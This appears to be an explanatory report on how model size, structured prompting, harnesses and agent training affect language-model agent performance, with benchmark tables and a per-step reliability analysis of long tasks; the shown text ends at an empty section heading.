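# Model size and the performance of language-model agents: how large the gap is, and when better prompting closes it

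## What counts as a larger model, an agent and a structured prompt?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, which sets the values of its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers usually offer models in several sizes, and the larger ones cost more to run and usually perform better.

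An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and process paperwork. Larger models usually finish more of these tasks than smaller ones, but several research groups have reported small models that match or beat larger ones when given better instructions, tools and checks. What those reports show about size depends on what the researchers counted as "larger", what they changed and which agents they compared.

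### One office task, step by step

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes an office task that illustrates the loop. Managers have requested equipment. The agent must bring every department within its budget plus an emergency reserve, tell each manager what the request would cost, apply the company's reduction policy to any department still over the limit, and record the removals in a file. Here is an invented run for one department, with invented prices.

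The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. These tools read messages, look up prices and budgets, open company documents, send messages and write files. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the software recognises and carries out. In the first turn the model calls the tool that reads messages, and the software adds the result to the prompt: the sales manager wants three laptops and a projector. In the second turn the model looks up prices and the sales budget. Laptops cost $2,000 each and the projector costs $1,500, while the budget is $6,000 and the reserve is $1,000. The total of $7,500 is $500 more than the budget and reserve combined, so in the third turn the model opens the reduction policy, which removes the lowest-priority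 item first. That item is the projector. In the fourth turn the model sends the manager the total and writes the projector into the file. In the fifth it produces a short report with no tool call, so the software stops.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its agent software in these terms. A turn is one pass through the loop, and the loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call. An operator can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have ended the run above before the agent opened the policy. Every result stays in the prompt, so the prompt grows during the task. When it nears the model's input limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit instructions from early in the task.

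Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write the loop in symbols in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The history starts as the task description, h₀. At step t the language model, written as the function π, turns the history into an action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ), and the software appends the action and observation to the history, so hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ). Each action depends on the whole history, including any mistakes in it. If the model had misread the budget in the second turn, every later turn would have started from a wrong number. This is why per-step reliability, the probability that the model gets one step right, matters so much on long tasks.

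Many tasks need no loop. Kim and colleagues call a task agentic when interaction accounts for a large enough share of the achievable score. They take the best score any interacting system could reach, subtract the best score any single response could reach, and divide the difference by the first score. If interaction can reach 80% and a single response 20%, the ratio is 0.75. The equipment task qualifies easily because nobody can work out the total without looking up the prices.

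Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws a different distinction, between agents and workflows. In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model only carries out each one. In practice the boundary is not sharp, because a common way to help a small model is to fix some of the order for it.

Testers score agents by results. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Because a model's output varies between runs, testers run each task several times. The success rate is the share of attempts the agent completes correctly.

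### Parameters and active parameters

The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, in billions (B). A dense model uses all its parameters to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has both a total parameter count and an active parameter count, which is the number of parameters used for each token.

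The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models from Google DeepMind, whose parameters anyone can download, that includes both kinds. The name of one model, the 26B-A4B, means that it has about 26 billion parameters in all and about 4 billion active. The 26B-A4B runs almost as fast as a 4B model. The family's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 128 experts for it, of which 8 process each token, plus one that every token shares. The two smallest models have an "effective" parameter count instead, which leaves out large lookup tables.

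The card also gives scores on Tau2, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service conversations:

| Gemma 4 model | Total parameters | Active or effective parameters | Tau2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1B | 2.3B | 24.5% |
| E4B | 8B | 4.5B | 42.2% |
| 12B | 11.95B | 11.95B | 69.0% |
| 26B-A4B | 25.2B | 3.8B | 68.2% |
| 31B | 30.7B | 30.7B | 76.9% |

On this benchmark, the 26B-A4B performs like a dense model about half its total size. It scores level with the 12B, despite having more than twice as many total parameters, and 26 percentage points above the E4B, despite having fewer active parameters. Neither total nor active parameter count therefore predicts how these models rank.

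Two other measurements place mixture-of-experts models between their two counts, or nearer the total. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models factual questions that ranged from common knowledge to the very obscure. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models of known size, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%, presumably because the facts are stored in all the experts, including those idle at a given moment. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measures the error of a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to judge truth. The error was 0.071 for the 26B-A4B, compared with about 0.056 expected for a dense Gemma model of its total size and 0.131 for one of its active size. This evidence is thin, because only two mixture-of-experts models in that comparison had dense relatives, but it points the same way. Quoting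 only the active count of such a model therefore makes its successes look more surprising than they are.

### Why size is hard to compare across developers

"Small" has no fixed meaning. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough there to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10B parameters. Yang and colleagues call models small if they have 8B to 30B total parameters and 3B to 8B active, and contrast them with open models of more than 1,000B. The 26B-A4B is small by their definition, but its total parameter count is above 10B.

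A bigger obstacle is that most developers of the strongest commercial models do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders can only estimate them roughly. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) had models guess the next word in 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, because larger models memorise more of such texts. This method gives a lower bound, which is 111B for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Li's factual questions put the same model at about 1,100B, with a 90% range from 334B to 3,400B. The two results are compatible but still leave the size uncertain by a factor of ten. Estimates from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more because they depend on guesses about the developer's hardware. Li's method also fails for models that often decline to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236B and the earlier Opus 4.6 at well over 1,000B, a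 difference Li attributes to refusals rather than a smaller model.

Researchers studying the effect of size therefore use substitutes. The cleanest is a family of open models from one developer, like the Gemma models above, with public parameter counts and broadly similar training. Even then, the comparison holds only within a generation. On Google DeepMind's model card, the older Gemma 3 27B scores 16.2% on Tau2, while the new E2B scores 24.5% at about a fifth of the total size. However, the older model ran without a reasoning mode.

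The price tier is another substitute. OpenAI sells GPT-5.4 in nano, mini and full versions, and Nikolić's floors for them rise in that order (2B, 12B and 111B). Tier labels are much less informative across generations or companies. Nikolić's floor for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (124B) is higher than the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash (104B), which is from a supposedly bigger tier of an earlier generation.

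Kim and colleagues used a general capability score, the Intelligence Index, which combines results from tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Their nine models scored from 42 to 71. The correlation between the index and each model's average success as a single agent on their six benchmarks was only 0.45. The relationship between capability scores and size also changes over time. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month at a fixed parameter count, because developers keep finding better ways to train. A study that ranks models by capability can show that more capable models make better agents, but not how much of the difference comes from parameters.

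### Four ways to improve an agent without a larger model

Structured prompting means giving a model organised text, such as a plan, rules, worked examples or an output format, without changing its parameters. For the equipment task, that might be a numbered list of steps, a rule to use the reserve before cutting anything, one finished department as an example, and a template for the reply to managers. The text is the easiest part of an agent to change. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) contrasts this with training, noting that a developer who finds the text is wrong can edit it and restart the agent.

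Developers can also change the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompt and tools, manages its context, checks its actions and determines when to stop. Hugging Face uses "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the layer of instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for comparing models, as long as one tracks whether an improvement came from the harness's text or its code.

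A rule such as "Do not send the same message twice" can be a line in the prompt, which the model may overlook on its thirtieth turn, or a hook, which is code that runs when the model calls a tool. In Yang and colleagues' harness for the equipment task, a hook blocks the model from sending a recipient an identical message and returns an error with an instruction to move on. A skill is a folder of written procedure that an agent can load for a kind of task. It may contain text alone or text and scripts, so the term doesn't specify which kind of help the agent received.

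Another way to improve an agent is to use more computation at run time. The model can reason at greater length before each action, which Anthropic's software controls with an "effort" setting, or the agent can attempt the task several times. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while all three succeed with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. The 98% figure is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt, as a programmer's test suite can. Repeated attempts are less suitable when each one has outside effects, such as sending a sales manager emails that contradict earlier ones. In Li's tests, longer reasoning raised factual scores in 18 of 30 pairs of models. The average gain across all 30 pairs was 2.3 points, and there was no gain on the most obscure facts. Longer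 reasoning may help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it doesn't add new ones.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. For small models it can take only a few GPU-hours, according to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. A fine-tuned small model that beats a larger one is therefore evidence about the effect of training, and only weak evidence about the effect of prompting.

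Published results often mix these routes, and many gains described as "prompting" also involve tools and code. On the equipment task the 26B-A4B went from 75.0% to 98.3%, but the new harness combined a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and the message-blocking hook, so we can't tell from those two scores how much each contributed. *Building effective agents* gives a smaller example. While preparing an agent for a software-repair benchmark, Anthropic's engineers spent more time on its tools than on its overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved to another folder, so they changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped.

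### The four-cell design

To see how help changes the gap between a small and a large model, a researcher needs four measurements, two for each model, with and without the help. The success rates below are invented.

| | Plain | With help | Gain from help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Large model | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Large model's lead | 20 points | 15 points | |

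The small model with help beats the large model without it, 60% to 50%. A company needs this comparison if it already runs the large model without any special harness and is considering a switch to the small one with help. But when both models receive the same kind of help, the large model still leads by 15 points, down from 20 when neither receives it.

If the help had raised the large model to 95%, the helped small model would still beat the plain large one by 10 points, but the matched gap would have grown from 20 points to 35. If the help had raised the large model only to 60%, the matched gap would have disappeared. The small model with better prompts overtakes the plain large model in all three cases, so a study that never gives the large model the same help cannot show which case holds.

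The missing measurement matters less when the plain large model is already close to perfect. If it scores 97% without help, help can add at most three percentage points. But a task that easy also reveals little about the other benefits of the model's size.

Researchers also have to decide whether "the same help" means giving both models identical text and tools or spending equal effort tuning the help to each. Kim and colleagues kept prompts identical across conditions, and they list not optimising them for each model as a limitation. Instructions written to correct a small model's mistakes may do little for a large model that never made them, and a harness built around the large model may limit the small one's performance.

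Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per configuration on two of their benchmarks, and each success rate was typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. With that few tasks, the 15-point lead in the table could easily vanish or double by chance, and finding "no significant difference" between the two helped models would be weak evidence that they perform equally well.

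## How much better do larger models do on agent tasks?

Within one family of models, the larger ones usually complete more agent tasks, but the gap varies widely. Moving from 8B to 32B adds 12 percentage points on one set of benchmarks and about two on another. Training a model specifically for agent work often adds more than that without adding parameters, and a newer small model can score nearly twice as high as an older one of the same size.

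### One family at several sizes

*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 437 tasks modelled on real requests. In 182 tasks, the agent has to find and combine online tools, for example to fetch China's annual GDP figures from the World Bank and fit a forecasting model to them. Another 57 require cleaning and analysing messy data files, and 198 require finding something from a vague or partly wrong description. The agent has 27 basic tools and up to 100 rounds. Every correct answer is a short string or a number, and a judge model decides whether the agent's answer matches it. The judge, Qwen3-235B, is also one of the 15 models tested, but human checkers who inspected the outputs of four other models agreed with 98.9% of its verdicts.

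Xi and colleagues had each model attempt each task three times. In their results table, the 8B, 32B and 235B versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, solved 8.70%, 13.50% and 25.40% of tasks in at least one of the three attempts. Their text mistakenly gives 10.53% for the 32B, which is the score of the 8B with its reasoning mode on. The success rates over all 1,311 attempts per model were 4.1% for the 8B (54 successes), 6.6% for the 32B (86) and 14.0% for the 235B (184). The 8B failed all 171 of its attempts at data analysis.

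Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, trained the AgentFounder models to do research on the web. The agents can search, read pages, look up academic papers, run Python code and open files, with at most 128 tool calls per task, and a task counts as solved if the final answer is right. Average accuracy was 20.4% at 1B, 32.7% at 4B and 48.9% at 30B. The average probably covers four benchmarks: BrowseComp in English and in Chinese (questions whose answers are hard to find online), GAIA (general assistant tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The mean of these four matches the reported averages for the two outside models in the same comparison, but for AgentFounder-30B it is 46.9% rather than the reported 48.9%, so a difference of a couple of points between these averages means little.

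*Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for plain Qwen3 models, used as baselines for its own models. The 8B, 32B and 235B models averaged 23.8%, 36.0% and 52.0% on two benchmarks. Tau2 has about 300 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The multi-turn part of BFCL-V4 has about 800 tool-calling tasks in areas such as trading and vehicle control, some of which leave out a function or a detail that the agent needs. On both, the agent succeeds only if its work exactly matches the expected result, which on Tau2 means the final state of the company's records.

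| Models | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Points per doubling, first step | Points per doubling, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 32B, 235B on AgentGym2 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| AgentFounder 1B, 4B, 30B on web research | 20.4% | 32.7% | 48.9% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, 32B, 235B on Tau2 and BFCL-V4 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 6.1 | 5.6 |

The last two columns divide each gain by the number of times the total parameter count doubled. Each doubling added about six points on two of the benchmark sets but only one to three on AgentGym2, even though the models in the first and third rows are the same.

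### What shape of curve can three points support?

Agent performance also rose with size in older models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on examples of agent behaviour at 7B, 13B and 70B. They tested them on HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and found that performance kept rising with size "without any saturation". They concluded that more parameters guarantee better performance, but three sizes and one benchmark are too little evidence for that. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed that agent scores can be predicted from ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and programming. They fitted a curve to weaker models only, and it accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent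 tasks. Programming skill had a large weight in the prediction.

Ruan and colleagues pooled many families because, as they note, developers train a typical open family at only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions. Their formula helps to explain the table all the same. With the three capability scores they used reduced to one for simplicity, it has two parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ a + b·S

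S ≈ c + d·log C

Here p is the success rate, S is the model's general capability and C is the computation used to train it. The numbers c and d differ from family to family because some developers get more capability out of the same computation. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a 50% success rate means odds of 1 and a 20% rate means odds of 0.25. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If a developer trains every size in a family on the same data, doubling the parameters doubles C, which adds a fixed amount to log C and so multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor.

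In the table, that factor is between 1.25 and 1.4 at all six steps. If it is 1.3, doubling a model's size would raise its success rate from 5% to 6.4%, from 50% to 56.5%, or from 95% to 96.1%. The same improvement therefore looks tiny on a benchmark that is far too hard or far too easy for the model, and large on one of medium difficulty. This probably explains most of why Qwen3's size seems to matter so little on AgentGym2. For the same reason, a gap in percentage points on one benchmark is a poor guide to the gap on another.

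The agreement between the three rows is weak evidence for the formula, because a straight line against the logarithm of size fits the second and third rows about as well. Telling the two apart would require results from much larger or much smaller models, since the curves separate near 0% and 100%.

The largest model in each row is also hard to place by size, because all three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B uses about 22B per token, fewer than the dense 32B, and AgentFounder-30B uses about 3B, fewer than the 4B. If the models were ranked by active parameters, the best one in each row would fall in the middle or towards the small end, and performance would no longer rise smoothly with size. The 235B was also released later than the 8B and the 32B, so the last step in the first and third rows reflects both size and a few more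 months of progress in training.

The gap between model sizes also depends on whether reasoning is on. With reasoning, the three Qwen3 sizes scored 5.5%, 7.4% and 9.8% on AgentGym2, a spread of about four points, compared with ten for the non-reasoning versions. The large reasoning model interacted with its tools less than any other model tested, and Xi and colleagues suggest that it deliberated when it should have been exploring.

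The results of *EEGAgentBench* (2026) do not fit the fixed-factor picture well. The benchmark tests agents on analyzing recordings of brain activity and scores them from 0 to 1. Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B scored 0.233, 0.299 and 0.332. Models from the next generation, Qwen3.5, scored 0.459 at 35B, 0.485 at 122B and 0.501 at 397B. Larger models did better in both series, but the elevenfold increase in size from 35B to 397B raised the score less than half as much as the nearly fivefold increase from 1.7B to 8B, and the best score was only about half the maximum. Either size stops helping at some point on this kind of task, or something else, perhaps a lack of specialist knowledge about the recordings, limits all three Qwen3.5 models.

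Larger models in a family do better on average, often by around six points per doubling in size when the tasks are neither hopeless nor trivial. The evidence doesn't support extrapolating this trend to a 2,000B model or predicting the score of an untested size precisely.

### Training for agent work can outweigh size

AgentFounder-30B scored 48.9%, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B), which averaged 43.0%, and Kimi-K2 (about 1,000B), which averaged 29.6%. These comparisons are loose because Su and colleagues took the two large models' scores from other publications, which may have used different tools and prompts. They also ran plain Qwen3 models with their own tools, which gives a better comparison. On the four benchmarks above, the plain 30B model averages 15.8%, the plain 235B model averages 24.3%, and AgentFounder-30B averages 46.9%. Increasing the number of parameters nearly eightfold added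 8.5 points, while agent training added about 31 points to the 30B model.

Most of the 31 points came from ordinary fine-tuning. Training the untuned 30B on recorded agent runs mixed with general instructions brought its average to 40.8%. A more novel stage before fine-tuning, in which the model trained on about 300 billion tokens of agent data, added another six points. Much of that data was synthetic, consisting of questions, plans, tool calls and old runs that the team had rewritten as a series of choices.

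Lyu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward as a model attempts tasks. They built the tasks with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which also played the customers, simulated the tools and scored the results. After each round, it made the tasks harder. Simple jobs gained branches, so an agent booking a flight might find it sold out and have to look for a train. Some simulated customers began to lie, for instance claiming compensation that their membership level did not allow. After three rounds, the 8B model's score had risen from 23.8% to 47.4%, well above the 32B model without this training (36.0%) and within five points of the 235B (52.0%). On the telecoms tasks, the 8B rose from 7.9% to 53.5% and drew level with the 235B.

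The small model still depended on the large one, which supplied the training tasks and the rewards. The gains also shrank as the small models approached the 235B model's scores. The practice tasks, with their airlines, customers and membership rules, were quite similar to the tests. Web search made up little of the training, and on web-search benchmarks the 235B model still led the trained 8B model by 9.5 points on WebWalker, 6.8 on GAIA and 2.0 on XBench. Lyu and colleagues attribute part of this lead to the small models' input limit of 40,000 tokens, which long web pages soon fill.

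In the comparisons so far, the small model received training that the larger one did not. Three projects trained models of two sizes. Nex-AGI, a developer of open models, trained both Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1 for agent work, and Xi and colleagues tested the original and trained versions of each on AgentGym2. *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 8B and 32B Qwen3 models on the same kind of data. It tested them on Tau-bench, the forerunner of Tau2, and on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix 500 real bugs in public software so that the project's tests pass. The third project, AgenticQwen, includes a 30B-A3B version as well as the 8B.

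| Agent training | Benchmark | Models | Larger model's lead before | Larger model's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nex-N1 | AgentGym2 | 32B and 671B | 15.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Klear-AgentForge | Tau-bench, retail | 8B and 32B | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Klear-AgentForge | Tau-bench, airline | 8B and 32B | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Klear-AgentForge | SWE-bench Verified | 8B and 32B | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| AgenticQwen | Tau2 and BFCL-V4 | 8B and 30B-A3B | 12.4 | 2.8 |

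In four of the five rows the lead barely moved, though both models gained a great deal. On SWE-bench Verified, the 8B rose from 8.0% to 38.2% and the 32B from 23.0% to 55.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the 8B benefited more, which is true as a ratio, since its score rose nearly fivefold and the 32B's a little more than twofold. In percentage points, the 32B gained slightly more. The 23.0% may also be too high, because another of their tables lists 18.8% for the 32B in the same mode. With that figure, the 32B's lead grew from 10.8 points to 17.0.

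AgenticQwen is the exception, for two plausible reasons. Both of its trained models performed close to their 235B teacher, so the stronger one may have had little left to gain from it. The "larger" model also has only 3B active parameters, compared with 8B for the smaller one, which Lyu and colleagues give as the reason the two match on some benchmarks. The evidence that training can substitute for size is therefore strong when a trained small model is compared with a large one without that training, and much weaker when both have had it.

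The amount of training data matters too. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained 8B models on between 316 and 100,000 examples. Going from about 32,000 to 100,000 examples raised the score on a 100-task version of SWE-bench Verified from 26.3% to 39.7%, with no sign of levelling off. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the same increase raised the score only from 7.9% to 10.9%. If the odds formula is right, some of the difference between these gains again comes from benchmark difficulty rather than training.

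### Newer small models against older ones

At a fixed size, moving to a newer generation of models can also improve performance as much as several doublings in size. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B scored 16.7% on it, and the later Qwen 3.8 27B, with the same number of parameters, scored 32.1%. The larger 125B Qwen 3.8 Flash Next scored 55.1%. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that training may influence performance more than size, but these scores don't quite support that, since the newer generation added 15 points and the larger model added another 23. However, the larger model has more than four times the parameters and a different architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

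*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tests models on 500 customer-support scenarios, using a simulated customer and five judge models. Qwen3-14B passed 14.4% of the scenarios on average, and Qwen3.5-27B passed 27.8%. If each doubling of size multiplies the odds of passing by 1.3, the extra size alone would have raised the older model to about 18%. The remaining ten points or so come from the newer generation, consistent with the paper's conclusion that generation matters more than parameter count.

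Some of the difference between model families exists before any agent training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compares six base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to be assistants. They differed widely in how many software bugs they could fix, and their ranking was nearly the same under two different harnesses (rank correlation 0.89). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was one of the consistently strong models, with only 3B active parameters.

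Parameter count is a poor guide to agent performance across model families. In tests that *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) draws on, a 4.7B Qwen model outscored another developer's 35.5B mixture-of-experts model on the same eighteen tasks. On EEGAgentBench, Qwen3.6-27B scored about 0.43, roughly the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.439), which has at least 1,000B parameters. The best open model on that benchmark, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.530 and beat all four models with published parameter counts of 1,000B or more.

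### How far behind are small models in late 2026?

The gap between small models and the largest ones can also be measured in time. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single high-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the strongest models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists shorter lags for open models of any size, about three months in an estimate from October 2025 and four months in one from May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's combined index of capability, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

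The estimate for small models is more than a year old and is based on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, a general intelligence index and users' votes between pairs of chatbots, which mostly test single answers. Small models could lag further behind on agent tasks that require getting thirty steps right. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

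Recent agent benchmarks suggest that the gap is still wide on demanding work. In the customer-support study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 45.0% of scenarios, 17.2 points more than Qwen3.5-27B, and all five judges ranked it higher. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-27B alongside its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the flagship trailed only Kimi K3 and a few proprietary models in independent tests at launch. The 27B model appears in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a November benchmark in which agents program open language models by working directly on their weights. Scores are on an index where zero means no improvement over a baseline.

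| Model | Index |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 7.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 4.1 |

The 27B model scores about the same as the smallest models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and all of them score more than 20 points below the middle group. For the closed models, this compares price tiers, and size only indirectly. Within Anthropic's 5.5 models, though, the drop from Sonnet to Haiku is 25 points, compared with a four-point gap between Opus and Sonnet. Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode raised its score by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero.

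## Why does model size matter more as tasks get longer?

A larger model usually makes slightly fewer mistakes per step, and this small difference compounds over a long task. A short formula describes the effect, but real agents violate its assumptions in several ways, some of which widen the gap between small and large models and some of which narrow it.

### How small differences compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task because nothing repairs it. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. To find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(s). The horizon length is therefore

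H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 0.5, a per-step reliability of 0.95 gives a horizon of about 14 steps, 0.99 gives about 69, and 0.999 gives about 693. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show up on a test of single steps, but it takes the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Requiring a 90% chance of success instead of 50% shortens the horizon at 99% per step from 69 steps to about ten.

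Here is how the formula treats two invented models, a small one that gets 95% of steps right and a large one that gets 99% right:

| Steps in the task | Small model succeeds | Large model succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 points |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 46 points |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 54 points |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 36 points |
| 300 | 0% | 5% | 5 points |

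Even under this formula, the gap grows only until tasks reach about 40 steps, then shrinks because the large model eventually fails too.

### A long task with nothing to plan

The formula favours larger models only if they are more reliable per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and outputs the new total. If "coach" is −31 and "alarm" is 88, the correct totals after those two words are −31 and 57. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

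Sinha and colleagues ran 100 samples on each of four Qwen3 models (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B) and three Gemma 3 models (4B, 12B and 27B). All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first word. In both families, larger models kept the total right for considerably longer. The benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off, though they did not fit a scaling law because they had tested so few sizes. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant 99% reliability per turn, a model's chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69, so Qwen3-32B must have become less reliable as it went along.

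The prompt supplied both the facts and the plan, so the common explanations for larger models' advantage, that they store more facts or plan better, can't explain this result. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle either, since the models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when the researchers tested each skill separately. Accuracy declined slowly when the models had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Some of the 8B model's failures were rule violations, because it often wrote out the sum in the space reserved for the answer.

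One possible explanation is that a larger network contains many redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. If so, combining many answers from a small model might have the same effect. In one experiment, researchers sampled Gemma 3 12B repeatedly at each turn and took the most common answer, using about as many tokens as the model would have used to reason step by step. This improved accuracy only marginally and did not match a larger model answering directly, let alone the 12B model reasoning step by step. Voting can only remove mistakes that vary between samples, so it doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one model.

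When a single turn contained many words, step-by-step reasoning mattered far more than size. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 (671B) and Kimi K2 (about 1,000B) could not reliably add up more than six numbers in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Among models that reasoned, larger ones again lasted longer when each turn had ten words.

### Why a model becomes less reliable during a run

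The decline could come from the length of the growing history or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with prepared ones and made a chosen fraction of them wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

Even when the history was entirely correct, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1. Larger models declined less, and those above 200B parameters were almost perfect. Length alone therefore harms small models more, so the gap in per-step reliability widens during a run, which adds to the compounding in the formula.

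With wrong answers in the history, all models that answered directly became less accurate, whatever their size, including Kimi K2. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a history full of mistakes. Qwen3 models in their trained reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was right or entirely wrong. Asking a model to reason was not enough to prevent the effect, since it still occurred in Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning. The Qwen3 models may have avoided it because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

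*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a single wrong value can persist. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed a ledger one record at a time and had to number each line. It never miscounted in 16,000 lines. When Serval altered one line in the history so that its number was ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

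A similar problem affects tool calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. In all six models, having the failed call and its error message in the history made the same call more likely. The models reproduced the failed call word for word in 19% of cases after a failure, compared with 0% before it. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call available to copy, and the error message did little to offset it.

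Serval also ran the ledger task on Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B. Each model had to flag records it had already seen. After step 173, the error rate on this flagging was 1.3% per step for the 8B, 0.16% for the 14B and 0.05% for the 32B. But the median step of the first error of any kind was 31.5 for the 4B, 147.5 for the 8B, 173 for the 14B and only 100.5 for the 32B. In 20 further runs, the 32B failed within 25 steps five times and completed all 400 steps without an error six times. A larger model can therefore make far fewer errors late in a run and still typically fail sooner, if it is prone to errors near the start.

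*Staying on Task* (2026) found little benefit from model size on very long inputs. It tested models on tasks such as arithmetic, sorting identifiers and transforming tables, with inputs from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the accuracy of a 122B Qwen model fell from 88% to 44%. At the longest length, it was only three points ahead of a 35B Qwen model.

### One mistake leads to another in real agents

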